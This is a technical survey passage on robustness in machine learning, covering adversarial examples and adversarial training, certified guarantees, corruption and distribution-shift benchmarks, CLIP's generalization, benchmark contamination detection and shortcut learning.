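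Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggested that adversarial examples can arise from a model's ordinary errors, without any special flaw. For a simple, high-dimensional artificial dataset, they proved that a model's error rate limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. The limit holds for any model, and the networks they trained came close to it. If the same were true of real images, removing adversarial examples would require removing almost all ordinary errors, but the proof covers only the artificial data.

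### From 2013 to 2020

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for neural networks, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. On ImageNet, the changes could be too small for people to see. Networks with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered image, which suggested that the problem wasn't specific to one training run.

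Researchers disagreed about the cause. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several explanations, including rare "pockets" among the possible inputs, linearity, the errors models already make on noisy images, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Another is that models use patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can disrupt. The paper also notes that linear classifiers don't always have the problem, which counts against linearity as a complete explanation.

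Researchers proposed many defenses, and many of them failed. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published a form of adversarial training that still achieves 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under later, stronger tests. Several defenses from 2019 and 2020 classified around 90% of unaltered images correctly but less than 1% under the same tests, because they had blocked particular attacks without making the model's answers stable.

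Researchers set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2020 to distinguish real gains in robustness from apparent ones. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four methods of searching for perturbations that cause errors. Researchers can also submit results from searches tailored to a particular defense, and the leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

### Adversarial training

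Adversarial training puts the worst case into the training objective. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each training image, the program first searches for a perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. It takes several small steps, typically ten, and after each one it resets any value that has changed too much to the nearest allowed value. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. The program has to repeat the search as training continues because the perturbations that most increase the loss change with the model. With ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

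In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, adversarial training reduced the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This result is expected from the linear example, since random changes rarely line up with the weights.

A model that withstands small changes to its training images may not withstand them on new images. Montasser proves that for some classes of models, choosing the model that best withstands perturbations of the training data can fail badly on new data, even where the same approach would work for ordinary accuracy. Any method that must pick a single model from the class can fail in this way, but taking a majority vote among several models avoids the problem.

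Stability may also require much larger models. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. Under assumptions about the data, including some unavoidable error, the paper proves that a model with about as many parameters as training examples can't both fit those examples closely and be very stable. Doing both takes a number of parameters on the order of the number of examples times the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that product is about 154 million, though the theorem doesn't specify constant factors and the relevant dimension may be smaller than the number of pixel values.

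### Certified guarantees

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change the model's correct answer for a given input, which a failed search for such a perturbation doesn't prove. In the linear example, no perturbation within the budget can move the score by more than 1.57, so an image with a score of 2 will remain a "horse". For a deep network, verification software calculates a limit on how far the scores can move. If the correct label would still have the highest score at that limit, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. Otherwise, the answer may still be safe, because the calculated limit can be higher than the true one.

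The true robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a certificate and the share that survive an attack. For one verifiable model from 2020, RobustBench lists these as 32.24% and 32.64%, so the uncertainty is less than half a percentage point. The trade-off was an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. Most models on the leaderboard have no certificate, and their scores can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which moved it from first place to second.

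These are some of the leaderboard's entries for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, with a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Verifiable model (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

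On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% robust accuracy. No entry on these leaderboards is newer than 2024, so they provide little evidence about later methods.

Models are unlikely to match people's accuracy on attacked images, about 90%, through larger size and more data alone. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leading model on 300 million artificial images. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited data.

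### Worst cases, corruptions and rewordings

Researchers commonly test stability in three ways. They apply worst-case perturbations, random or natural corruptions that occur without an attacker (such as noise, blur, fog and compression), or, for language, rewordings that keep the meaning. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

Tibo and colleagues' framework precisely defines the difference between random and worst-case tests in terms of the share of inputs near a given input that get the same answer as it does. A random test measures that share, while a worst-case test requires it to be 100%. If the share is 99.99%, random noise will almost never change the answer, but an attacker needs to find only one of the exceptions. The benchmark *PRBench* (2025) measures this probabilistic robustness separately from worst-case robustness.

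Passing a worst-case test doesn't ensure success on corruptions either, because many ordinary corruptions are outside the budget. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels exceeds a budget of 8, but a horse in the photograph is still easy to recognize. RobustBench's maintainers cite studies in which adversarial training also helped with kinds of change absent from training, though the definition of worst-case robustness doesn't guarantee this.

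The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather and digital effects to ImageNet photographs at several levels of severity. For each corruption $c$, the score adds up a model's error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ and divides by the total for a reference model:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

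The mean corruption error averages a model's error over all corruptions. It includes errors the model would make even without the corruption, so a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate in general, even if corruption still lowers its accuracy by the same amount.

The number of words changed in a rewording is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "no" from "the scan shows no fracture" reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Researchers therefore need people or other software to check that the meaning is the same. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' consistency results concerned only the text of a question, so they aren't evidence of how the same models handle a blurred image. Later tests of language models also reword whole problems.

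### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models take an image and a question, and answer in words. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven such models with downloadable weights in *VLM-RobustBench*. They altered the images in 49 ways, most at three severities, for 133 settings in all, and kept the wording of the questions fixed.

How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the image, strong darkening lowered the nine main models' accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which slightly scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and the worst resampling effect reduced one model's accuracy by 34. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to spatial distortion because they process images as a grid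 of small patches, and distortion disrupts the contents of those patches.

Some of these losses may not be faults. Tibo and colleagues point out that robustness tests usually assume, implicitly, that a change preserves the correct answer. Mirroring an image, which lowered the MMBench score by 6.9 points, swaps left and right. Saxena and colleagues still graded the answers against the original key, so a model that read the mirrored image correctly would be marked wrong on any question about which object is on the left.

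A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% with the images and only 7.1 points less without them. Its average accuracy rose slightly when the images were altered. Its accuracy was stable on this test largely because it made little use of the images.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an older open model that feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model, against worst-case perturbations. With its standard encoder, LLaVA averaged 54.6% on four question-answering tests with unaltered images and 0% under the strongest attack, which had a budget of 8/255. Replacing the encoder with one trained adversarially on a very large set of captioned images, then adversarially training the combined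 system, raised accuracy under this attack to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 49.4%.

Adversarial training of the system with its standard encoder lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that the system needs an encoder with stable features before adversarial training.

Adding random noise to an image hardly affects the standard model's ordinary answers and can undo much of the damage from an attack. Attacked images are unstable, so a small random change tends to move the encoder's output back toward its output for the original image. This defense fails against an attacker who knows exactly how it works and adapts, so it is weaker than a guarantee that covers every change within the attack budget.

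### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether a model must give up ordinary accuracy to gain robustness. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict is inherent and not a result of poor training. In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

The most complete comparison so far, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), found that nearly every published robust model was less accurate on unaltered images than similar ordinary models. It compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary model for the dataset. The average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points in a fairer comparison, with ordinary models of the same or a similar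 design. Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The most robust ImageNet model had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

The size of the gap is uncertain because about half of the matches rely on a related design. More importantly, a survey of published models can't establish whether the gap is unavoidable. Some evidence suggests that it isn't. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were both more stable and more accurate.

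Tibo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different meanings of robustness. They cite work that found a conflict when perturbations could produce images unlike any real photograph, but not when the altered images had to remain realistic. If that is right, part of the conflict comes from requiring stability on images that never occur naturally. Whether to require such stability depends on whether one expects an attacker.

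### Distance as a stand-in for meaning

The case for this view began with changes that no person would notice, but the tests measure distances between pixels, and a change within the standard limit can still alter what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A model that changed its answer on one of those images might be right, but the benchmark would count the new answer as an error. The researchers conclude that perfect robustness by this measure is impossible, and that attacks should be required to produce images that still match their labels.

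The size of the budget is also partly a matter of convenience. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from precision applies only to changes smaller than one brightness level, but the standard budget for CIFAR-10 is eight levels, and they used about 64 for handwritten digits. They justified the larger figure by noting that people can still read the digits. This standard is reasonable, but it depends on the dataset and on human judgment, and no fixed distance captures it.

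A model with low robust error can still fail in other ways. It might ignore small changes that *should* alter its answer. It might also sort images differently from people, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports for robust classifiers.

Defenders can reply that a narrow criterion can at least be checked. Software can search the set of changes in which "no value moves by more than 8/255", but "no change that a person would notice" doesn't define such a set. The exact limit allowed researchers to expose defenses that didn't work and to prove guarantees for some that did. RobustBench's maintainers say they started with these distances because they are the most studied, and list uses for the resulting models in security, interpretability and adapting models to new tasks.

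This argument defends the test well, but the definition less well. Montasser's formula allows for any set of changes, so the hard part is choosing them. A model has a real fault if it fails on an image that people still read easily, but passing the test shows only that it is stable under the changes its testers chose.

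## Performance on inputs unlike the training data

On a stricter view, a robust model stays accurate on inputs unlike its training data, which neither equal performance across known groups nor resistance to small perturbations requires. The main argument for this view is that such accuracy would rule out memorization as an explanation, while accuracy on familiar inputs would not. A program that stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one can do well on familiar inputs, but it should fail where it has stored nothing similar. For instance, a stored table of sums that stops at 99 + 99 has no entry for 347 + 586.

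The other argument is practical. A kitchen robot has to work in homes its developers never visited. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a work on vision-language models, points out that most benchmarks use everyday photographs like those in the training data, while users submit medical images, charts, screenshots and pictures taken in odd lighting.

### Held-out examples, new domains and new combinations

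Suppose a model learns from photographs of cats and dogs and from sketches of cats. A cat photograph set aside before training is a held-out example. It is new to the model but comes from the training distribution. An X-ray of a cat belongs to a new domain, because the training data contained no X-rays. A sketch of a dog is a new combination of a known animal and a known style.

New combinations of familiar attributes are easy to study because researchers can list them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) arranged pairs of attributes, such as color and shape, in a grid. Four colors and four shapes make 16 pairs. If each color and each shape appears in two training pairs, the model trains on eight pairs and is tested on the other eight. Accuracy on the unseen pairs improved when the training data included more colors and shapes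 in more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same pairs.

With enough variety, the networks came to represent a pair as the sum of one vector for the color and one for the shape:

$$u_{(\text{color},\,\text{shape})} = u_{\text{color}} + u_{\text{shape}}$$

A network with this structure can work out a pair it has never met from three that it has:

$$u_{(\text{red},\,\text{circle})} = u_{(\text{red},\,\text{square})} - u_{(\text{blue},\,\text{square})} + u_{(\text{blue},\,\text{circle})}$$

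Uselis and colleagues prove that, given this structure, two training pairs per attribute value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the other pairs. Large pretrained models had this structure only in part, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was better than chance but far from perfect. Even LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of about 400 million captioned images, rarely or never includes such plausible combinations as "melted apple", so there are still plenty of pairs to test.

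A new combination of familiar parts can be at least as hard for a model as a new domain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on photographs and several styles of artwork. A version trained without sketches classified 30.1% of test sketches correctly, while one whose training data included sketches of *other* objects scored 28.1%.

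The researchers suggest that the model takes a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of certain objects, the model may learn that sketches always show those objects, and then choose among them when it gets a sketch of something else. To test this, the researchers replaced the training sketches with ones of objects that weren't possible answers on the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

### Noticing that an input is new

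Staying accurate on new inputs is a different ability from noticing that they are new. A cat-or-dog classifier has no correct label for a picture of a truck, so the useful response is to flag the picture as unfamiliar. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. They can score a model on how reliably it rates unfamiliar inputs as more unusual than familiar ones, without checking its labels.

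A model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs without being able to detect that they are unfamiliar, and the reverse is also possible. One X-ray model might interpret images from a new scanner correctly without flagging them as unusual. Another might interpret none of them well but flag them all for a radiologist. The second could be safer in a hospital, even though it would fail a test of accuracy on new inputs.

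The two abilities may still be connected. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) hypothesizes that a model has to represent an image's domain before it can learn to ignore the domain. The paper's training method makes CLIP more sensitive to domains while separating domain information from the information CLIP uses to classify.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that even very mild novelty caused a large drop in accuracy. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, the original source, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who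 picked it was its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the researchers could match the new set's selection frequencies to those of the old one. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each class.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The model in first place on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relationship well, with accuracies in percent:

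$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop. One was chance, which could explain only about one point, the margin of error for a test of 10,000 images. Another was overfitting to the old test. After years of comparing models on the same images, researchers might have favored models that happened to suit those images. The newest models should then have lost the most, but each point gained on the old test brought 1.11 points on the new one. This doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

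The remaining cause was a difference between the images themselves. The researchers tested the effect of such differences by building two more test sets from the same candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had picked. When the average selection frequency was 73%, as in the main set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets contained correctly labeled photographs from the same site. In a check with CIFAR-10, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the original and new images, so the new images seem to have been harder only for the models.

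### Accuracy on the line

The orderly relationship between old and new scores also appears outside rebuilt tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on the training distribution against their accuracy under various shifts. With the scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a line. Accuracy on the training distribution accounted for 99.6% of the variance on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

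Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though not as the true explanation. Give each classifier a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

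$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to a classifier's accuracy gives a linear function of its skill $s$. This holds for both tests, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. If $\sigma = 1$ and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 drops from 76% to 64%, and that of one with a skill of 2 drops from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points, as on the rebuilt ImageNet.

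Miller and colleagues included nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with stored training images. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, these classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks, losing no more accuracy than their ordinary scores predicted. So, at least for a mild shift, a drop of the predicted size can't show which models have merely memorized their training examples.

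A model's accuracy on data like its training data doesn't always predict its accuracy on other data. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models judge whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor, and the test slides come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. In a case like this, accuracy on slides from the training hospitals can't replace a test at the new hospital.

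### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, high accuracy under a shift may only reflect high accuracy in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

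Here $\beta$ is the trend fitted to ordinary models. The paper imagines one model that scores 80% on the usual test and 75% under a shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. Using the line for the rebuilt ImageNet as $\beta$, the predicted accuracies are:

- For the first model, 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points.
- For the second model, 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

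The second model is more accurate under the shift, but less so than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

Few of the paper's 204 models did much better than predicted. Of the methods they used, only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. On newly collected photographs, the largest gains over the prediction among accurate models were about one to two points, and one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

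High effective robustness isn't always useful, because a method can raise it while lowering accuracy on both tests. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on similar-looking video frames. But for one common network design, they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the models they were based on.

Generative classifiers may also help. Li and colleagues describe them as the first change of method, rather than data, to produce effective robustness. On Camelyon17, their classifier scored 90.8% at the new hospital, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training. But its accuracy on data like the training data was also 3.1 points higher, and results on this dataset are noisy. Li and colleagues see a clear improvement over the trend only on CelebA and CivilComments, where the mix of groups changes rather than the domain.

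### Did CLIP generalize to new domains?

The original CLIP seemed to break the pattern. It learned from 400 million images and their captions, mostly without the labels that earlier classifiers relied on. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. The paper's reasoning was that a model can't exploit patterns peculiar to a dataset it hasn't trained on.

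In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some models on the captions and others on the class labels of the same images. The captions didn't make the models more robust. The researchers also tested the size of the dataset, the wording of the captions used for classification and the loss function, and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

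Varied training data might teach a model features that carry over to unfamiliar kinds of image, or it might help only because the data already include the kinds used to test the model. Sketches, for example, are a new domain for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, so training data collected there probably include them.

#### Removing similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for close matches between LAION-400M and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data and 35% on those with no similar image.

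They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, about 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so near copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

#### Removing a whole domain

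Removing a sketch that resembles a test image still leaves other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set that the earlier study had pruned were renditions. They then selected 57 million photographs from LAION, trained CLIP on them alone, and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

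| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. On most rendition tests, the ratio between the first two models' accuracies stayed near 0.4 as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The paper's conclusion is that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-domain).

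That conclusion is a little too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of possible answers, so some of what the models learned from photographs did carry over. In the same study, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

#### Changing the baseline

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned this measure in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Effective robustness depends on a model's accuracy on inputs like its training data, but ImageNet meets that condition only for models trained on it. When the researchers instead measured this accuracy on a test drawn from the web-trained models' data, the models trained on ImageNet appeared more robust.

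They therefore predicted accuracy under a shift from both ordinary tests at once. Models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only baseline, and zero when both tests were used. The method is hard to apply to models with private training data because it requires knowing what each model was trained on.

The models' higher accuracy on sketches was real, but Shi and colleagues found that they could predict it from how well the models performed on images like their own training data. The apparent robustness is therefore not evidence of an extra ability to handle unfamiliar images.

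#### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) also argue that CLIP's robustness to natural shifts comes at least partly from overlap between its training data and the test data. CLIP was less robust than ImageNet-trained models to artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks, where its training data helped less.

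Experiments by Kempf and colleagues suggest that training on varied styles can help a model recognize objects in a style it hasn't seen. On test sketches, CLIP scored 19.5% when trained almost entirely on photographs and 30.1% when also trained on clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches. It scored 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the tested objects, so the other styles closed about 43% of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. But for very rough drawings from the game Quick, Draw!, generalization failed even with varied training data.

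If paintings and sketches are separate domains, as Kempf and colleagues treat them, the 30.1% means that CLIP generalized moderately well to a new domain. In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues class both as renditions, and by that definition CLIP had already trained on the domain.

The experiments suggest that most of CLIP's lead on artwork comes from the coverage of its training data, meaning that the data included images in similar styles, not near copies of the test images. The experiments used far less data than today's largest models, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data for language models, distinguishes contamination, which inflates test scores, from poor coverage, which makes models fail on unfamiliar inputs. Wider coverage makes a model more useful, but it leaves fewer inputs for testing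 whether the model can handle novelty.

### How to tell whether an input is new

Training data that include much of the web may also include test items or near copies of them, which is called contamination. No method can rule it out completely, and each of the usual methods misses something different.

#### Searching for shared text

The most direct method is to search the training data for runs of words from the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models whose developers listed every run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) in their benchmark questions. They then looked for the same runs in each training document, giving rare runs more weight. They removed documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks they reported on, and found that contamination was rare.

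A search for matching runs of eight tokens won't find items that someone has paraphrased or translated. It can also miss an item with one changed token. A 15-token question contains eight such runs, all of which include the eighth token, so changing that token removes every match. Shorter runs catch more edited copies but also more phrases that match by coincidence, and *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that published searches using different run lengths aren't comparable.

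#### Searching for shared meaning

A search can also compare meanings by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *IronLLM* (2026) searches the main training data for shared text and the later fine-tuning data for shared meaning. It counts a match only if the training example has the same meaning as the test item and asks for the same thing.

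*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) applied this idea to Olmo, a family of models with public training data. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, the researchers checked whether any of the 100 most similar training texts posed the same problem, even if worded differently. Most of the test problems had at least one duplicate, even though duplicates made up a tiny part of the training data. The true share of test problems with duplicates is probably higher, since checking more texts turned up more duplicates.

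The boundary between contamination and learning is unclear. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination depends on whether a model has seen related information that is enough to point to the answer, including fragments of solutions and discussions of the question. This criterion catches real leaks that a search for exact questions would miss. Taken literally, however, it means a textbook chapter that teaches the method would also count as contamination, even though a test of understanding should reward applying that method to a new problem.

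#### Testing the model itself

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, because most developers don't publish it, but they can look for signs of memorization in the model's behavior. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two methods that use the probabilities a language model assigns to text. One measures perplexity, which is how unexpected the tokens in a test item are to the model on average. The other uses only the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the theory that even a text's oddest words become predictable once a model has trained on it. Both methods can mistake plain, predictable writing for a memorized item.

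Another approach is to ask the model to recite a benchmark word for word. According to *Excess Separability*, this can reveal that the benchmark's file was in the training data, but not that its items appeared there individually or in paraphrase.

#### Using newer items

Questions written after a model's training data were collected can't be in the data. Using them is the simplest way to avoid testing a model on questions it was trained on, and it works even when the data are secret. It requires knowing the real cutoff date, which is difficult if a developer keeps training a model after its release. A new question may also repeat an old one, as exam questions often do. Once a question is published, it is new only to models whose training data were collected earlier.

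#### Rebuilding old tests

Researchers can also make a new version of an old test, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. Others have written new items for language-inference tests or altered known mathematics problems. If a model scores much lower on the new version, it may have memorized the old one.

The new version may also be harder. The three rebuilt ImageNet sets differed by about 14 points in average accuracy, although their images came from the same pool and none were in the old test. Giving both versions to people, or to models trained before the old test was published, helps separate difficulty from memorization. A good score on a rebuilt test still gives little evidence about performance in a new domain, because the new items are of the same kind as the old ones.

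## Why robust performance is taken as a sign of understanding

A model can succeed on a test without understanding by memorizing the test items or by relying on a shortcut. An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut, but a test on different inputs sometimes can. People who treat robustness as a sign of understanding mostly rely on this argument, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues set out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

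### Stars and moons

In one toy example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted the object, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had relied on position and ignored shape.

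At least three rules fit the training images. A model could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training data indicates which rule the researchers wanted.

Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by how far they keep working. Many possible rules fail even on the training images, such as answering "star" whenever any pixel is white. Other rules fit the training images but fail on new images of the same kind, as memorized answers do. Shortcuts pass that test too, but fail when the images change in some systematic way. The intended solution keeps working. Applied to the stars and moons, the ladder looks like this:

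| Rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | New sizes | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorized training images | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Location | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

A model that counts pixels would fail a test with new sizes, but a model that relies on location would pass. People decide which rule is the intended one. If the task were to sort pictures by position, location would be the intended rule and shape might be a shortcut.

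Shortcuts are often simpler than the intended rule, so a learner may prefer them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its data. In one example, the task is to judge whether two points lie exactly opposite each other on the same ring. If every connected pair in the training data happens to be an opposite pair, the learner can get every answer right by checking only whether the points are connected, which is simpler. In another, the task is to recognize a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training data contain only two such strings, listing them can take less space than stating the rule. Adding more such strings would eventually make the list longer than the rule, but adding more data of the same kind to the first example wouldn't remove its shortcut.

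### The word-overlap test

In the classic study *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs judged the second sentence to follow from the first whenever it contained no new words. This rule gives the right answer for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

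The training data did little to discourage the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model could label these correctly by learning that such pairs are contradictions, while still using the word-overlap rule for other pairs.

To find out, the researchers built a test set called HANS. It targets the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

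- The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced", which contains the words "the lawyer danced".
- The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. It fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which doesn't imply that the actor slept.

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd ones. They also used only verbs that had appeared in the training data at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the test required.

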